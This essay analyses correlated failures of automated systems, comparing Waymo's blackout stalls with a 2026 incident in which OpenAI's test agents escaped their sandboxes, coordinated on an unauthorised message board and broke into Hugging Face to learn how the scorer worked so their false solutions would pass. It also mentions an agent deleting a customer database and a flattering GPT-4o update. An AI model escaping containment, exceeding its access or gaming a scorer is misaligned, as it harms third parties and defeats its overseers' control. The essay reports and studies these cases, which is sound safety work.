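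The delays came from a safety measure. A Waymo car can cross a dark intersection by itself, but sometimes it first asks a remote worker to confirm that it may go. Waymo introduced this check "out of an abundance of caution" when it had fewer cars, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The check had worked in smaller power cuts. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, so the software could usually handle them, but there were more requests for confirmation than the company's roughly 70 remote workers could handle.

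Suppose each of 800 cars has a 1% chance of asking for help in any minute, independently of the others. About eight will ask per minute, and hardly ever more than 16, so a team that can answer 16 a minute keeps up easily. Now suppose a blackout raises the chance to 3%. About 24 cars ask in the first minute, and a queue forms. It grows until about 267 cars are waiting. The other 533 then make about 16 requests a minute, which the team can just answer, so the queue stops growing. Each car then waits about 17 minutes.

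The real queue may have been worse than this. Bryant Walker Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that companies that manage such requests badly can make delays grow well beyond what the staff shortage alone would cause. Some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so workers might have needed to free them in a particular order.

The cars failed together because they followed the same cautious rule and depended on the same few people, so a single event slowed down hundreds of them. This differs from a shared failure in which every copy of a model makes the same mistake, such as misjudging the same traffic light. Fortune (2025) reports that Philip Koopman called it an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software fault in the cars. A company's cars can therefore fail together even if they make few driving mistakes, and testing one car at a time would not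 reveal the problem.

Several features match Perrow's theory, including a safety measure that caused trouble and a failure that spread from the power grid to the streets and then to the fire service. But the hazard was foreseeable. Smith and a colleague had already called for emergency plans that allowed for remote workers being overwhelmed, and a federal advisory committee had recommended emergency planning in late 2024. A large power cut is also an obvious risk in a city with earthquakes. The failure was mostly one of planning, as Waymo's repairs suggest. Managers now get an alert when requests about dark traffic lights rise suddenly, and can mark an area as blacked out so that cars there ask for help less often.

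Human drivers caused gridlock that day too, and police had to direct traffic at some intersections. But hardly any taxi drivers would have stopped in the middle of an intersection to wait for someone else to confirm that they could go. Most would have edged across, a few of them dangerously. The cars' extra caution may have prevented some collisions, but it gave hundreds of vehicles the same reason to stop. If 829 human drivers had made mistakes, they would have made different ones at different times.

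### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran the agents in separate sandboxes, closed test environments meant to keep them away from each other and from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around these controls and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. An unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards did most of this.

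CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news report on the company's technical findings, dates the behaviour behind the break-in to May, more than two months before it happened. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments.

OpenAI asked outside researchers to study part of the incident. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages there, and about 700 took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI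 and Hugging Face incident*.

Early reports, such as one by Fortune (2026) in July, said the agents had searched Hugging Face's data for answers that would let them pass the test. METR later judged that they mainly wanted to understand the scorer, the program that decides whether an attempt counts as a success. The order of events in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) fits METR's judgment. The agents had a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept their cheating. Since they could already produce false solutions, knowing how the scorer checked solutions was more useful to them than the real answers.

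After OpenAI's staff investigated internally, they asked Hugging Face to cancel the access credentials the agents had used, and learned that Hugging Face had already cut off the agents' access by cancelling them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that this was how OpenAI found out that it was responsible for the attack.

The agents seem to have pursued an unwanted aim consistently rather than failed erratically. Hundreds of them worked towards the same result for days. Confused agents would have gone wrong in many unrelated ways, and most of their error would have come from variation between runs. The case therefore counts against the expectation, which Hägele and colleagues consider plausible, that future AI failures will resemble industrial accidents rather than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

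Although 700 agents took part, this is only one case. The agents read each other's messages, so one agent's discovery or bad idea could draw in the rest, and they were not 700 independent tests of what a single agent would do. About 500 of the agents on the board did not join the attack, and one refused because it considered the activity malicious.

The agents' aim also seems to have been narrow. According to Fortune, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's report said the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things" and acted fairly cautiously. The agents' behaviour fits Goodhart's law, but it doesn't show that they had any goal that would have lasted beyond the test.

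The agents had the complex interactions and tight coupling that Perrow warned about, even though OpenAI had designed its test on the assumption that they could not communicate. In that respect, the break-in resembles a normal accident. But two months of warnings make it hard to call the result unforeseeable. OpenAI's conduct has more in common with the *Challenger* disaster, where people also saw signs of trouble and carried on. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded its alignment work had failed as much as its security.

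Groups of people also cheat to raise a score. In 2011 state investigators concluded that 178 teachers and principals in Atlanta had taken part in cheating on their pupils' standardised tests. They had jobs and bonuses to protect, and many kept quiet out of fear. But they did not break into another organisation to find out how it marked the tests. If 1,200 security experts in separate rooms had started planning such a break-in, the law would have deterred many of them, and somebody would probably have told a manager.

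### What one failure can reveal

A single well-documented failure can refute a claim that something is impossible. The GPT-4o update showed that training changes that look safe separately may not be safe together. A case report also gives the order of events, so engineers can see where a check would have interrupted the sequence. For example, Replit's customer needed separate databases, and a more obedient agent would have only partly solved the problem.

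Case reports cannot show how common a failure is, because people don't write up the sessions in which an agent left the database alone. SaaStr's account would read the same whether one session in a thousand or one in ten million ended in a deletion. The failures people write about are also unlikely to be typical. If 10% of an AI system's failures are strange, and people write up half of those but only 1% of the ordinary ones, about 85% of the write-ups will describe a strange failure.

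Hindsight also makes the signs that OpenAI missed before July seem obvious. To judge whether the staff should have recognised them, an investigator would need to know how many similar alerts that spring had turned out to be harmless. If there were only three, ignoring the fourth was careless, but with 3,000 the problem would be that staff had more alerts than they could investigate.

Companies decide much of what outsiders learn. Anthropic wrote that it does not usually share so much technical detail about its servers. OpenAI first explained the flattering model by saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, found that post "relatively thin". OpenAI described the overruled testers later, in its longer report on May 2.

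Waymo at first disclosed even less. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a regulator's conference on January 9, a company representative said stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". The company claimed the total number of stops was confidential and did not release it until three weeks later. At the city's hearing in March, it still declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many cars it had for each remote worker.

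An outside investigation helps, but the company may still set its limits. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, so their report could not settle how the behaviour had developed since May. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report says otherwise, which addresses concerns about censorship but not about scope. The records may also mislead. In the agents' case, noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were fake.

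METR has since called for broader investigations, which it says could take weeks or months. The Decoder lists some of the questions they should answer, including which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people, and whether particular training runs had taught them the behaviour. Some critics go further and want AI companies to give investigators the kind of access American authorities have after a plane crash.

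With better access, we could explain each failure more fully, but nobody could calculate a failure rate without also knowing how much the systems were used. Replit, for example, could report how many sessions its agents ran with access to live data, and in how many of those a customer lost data.
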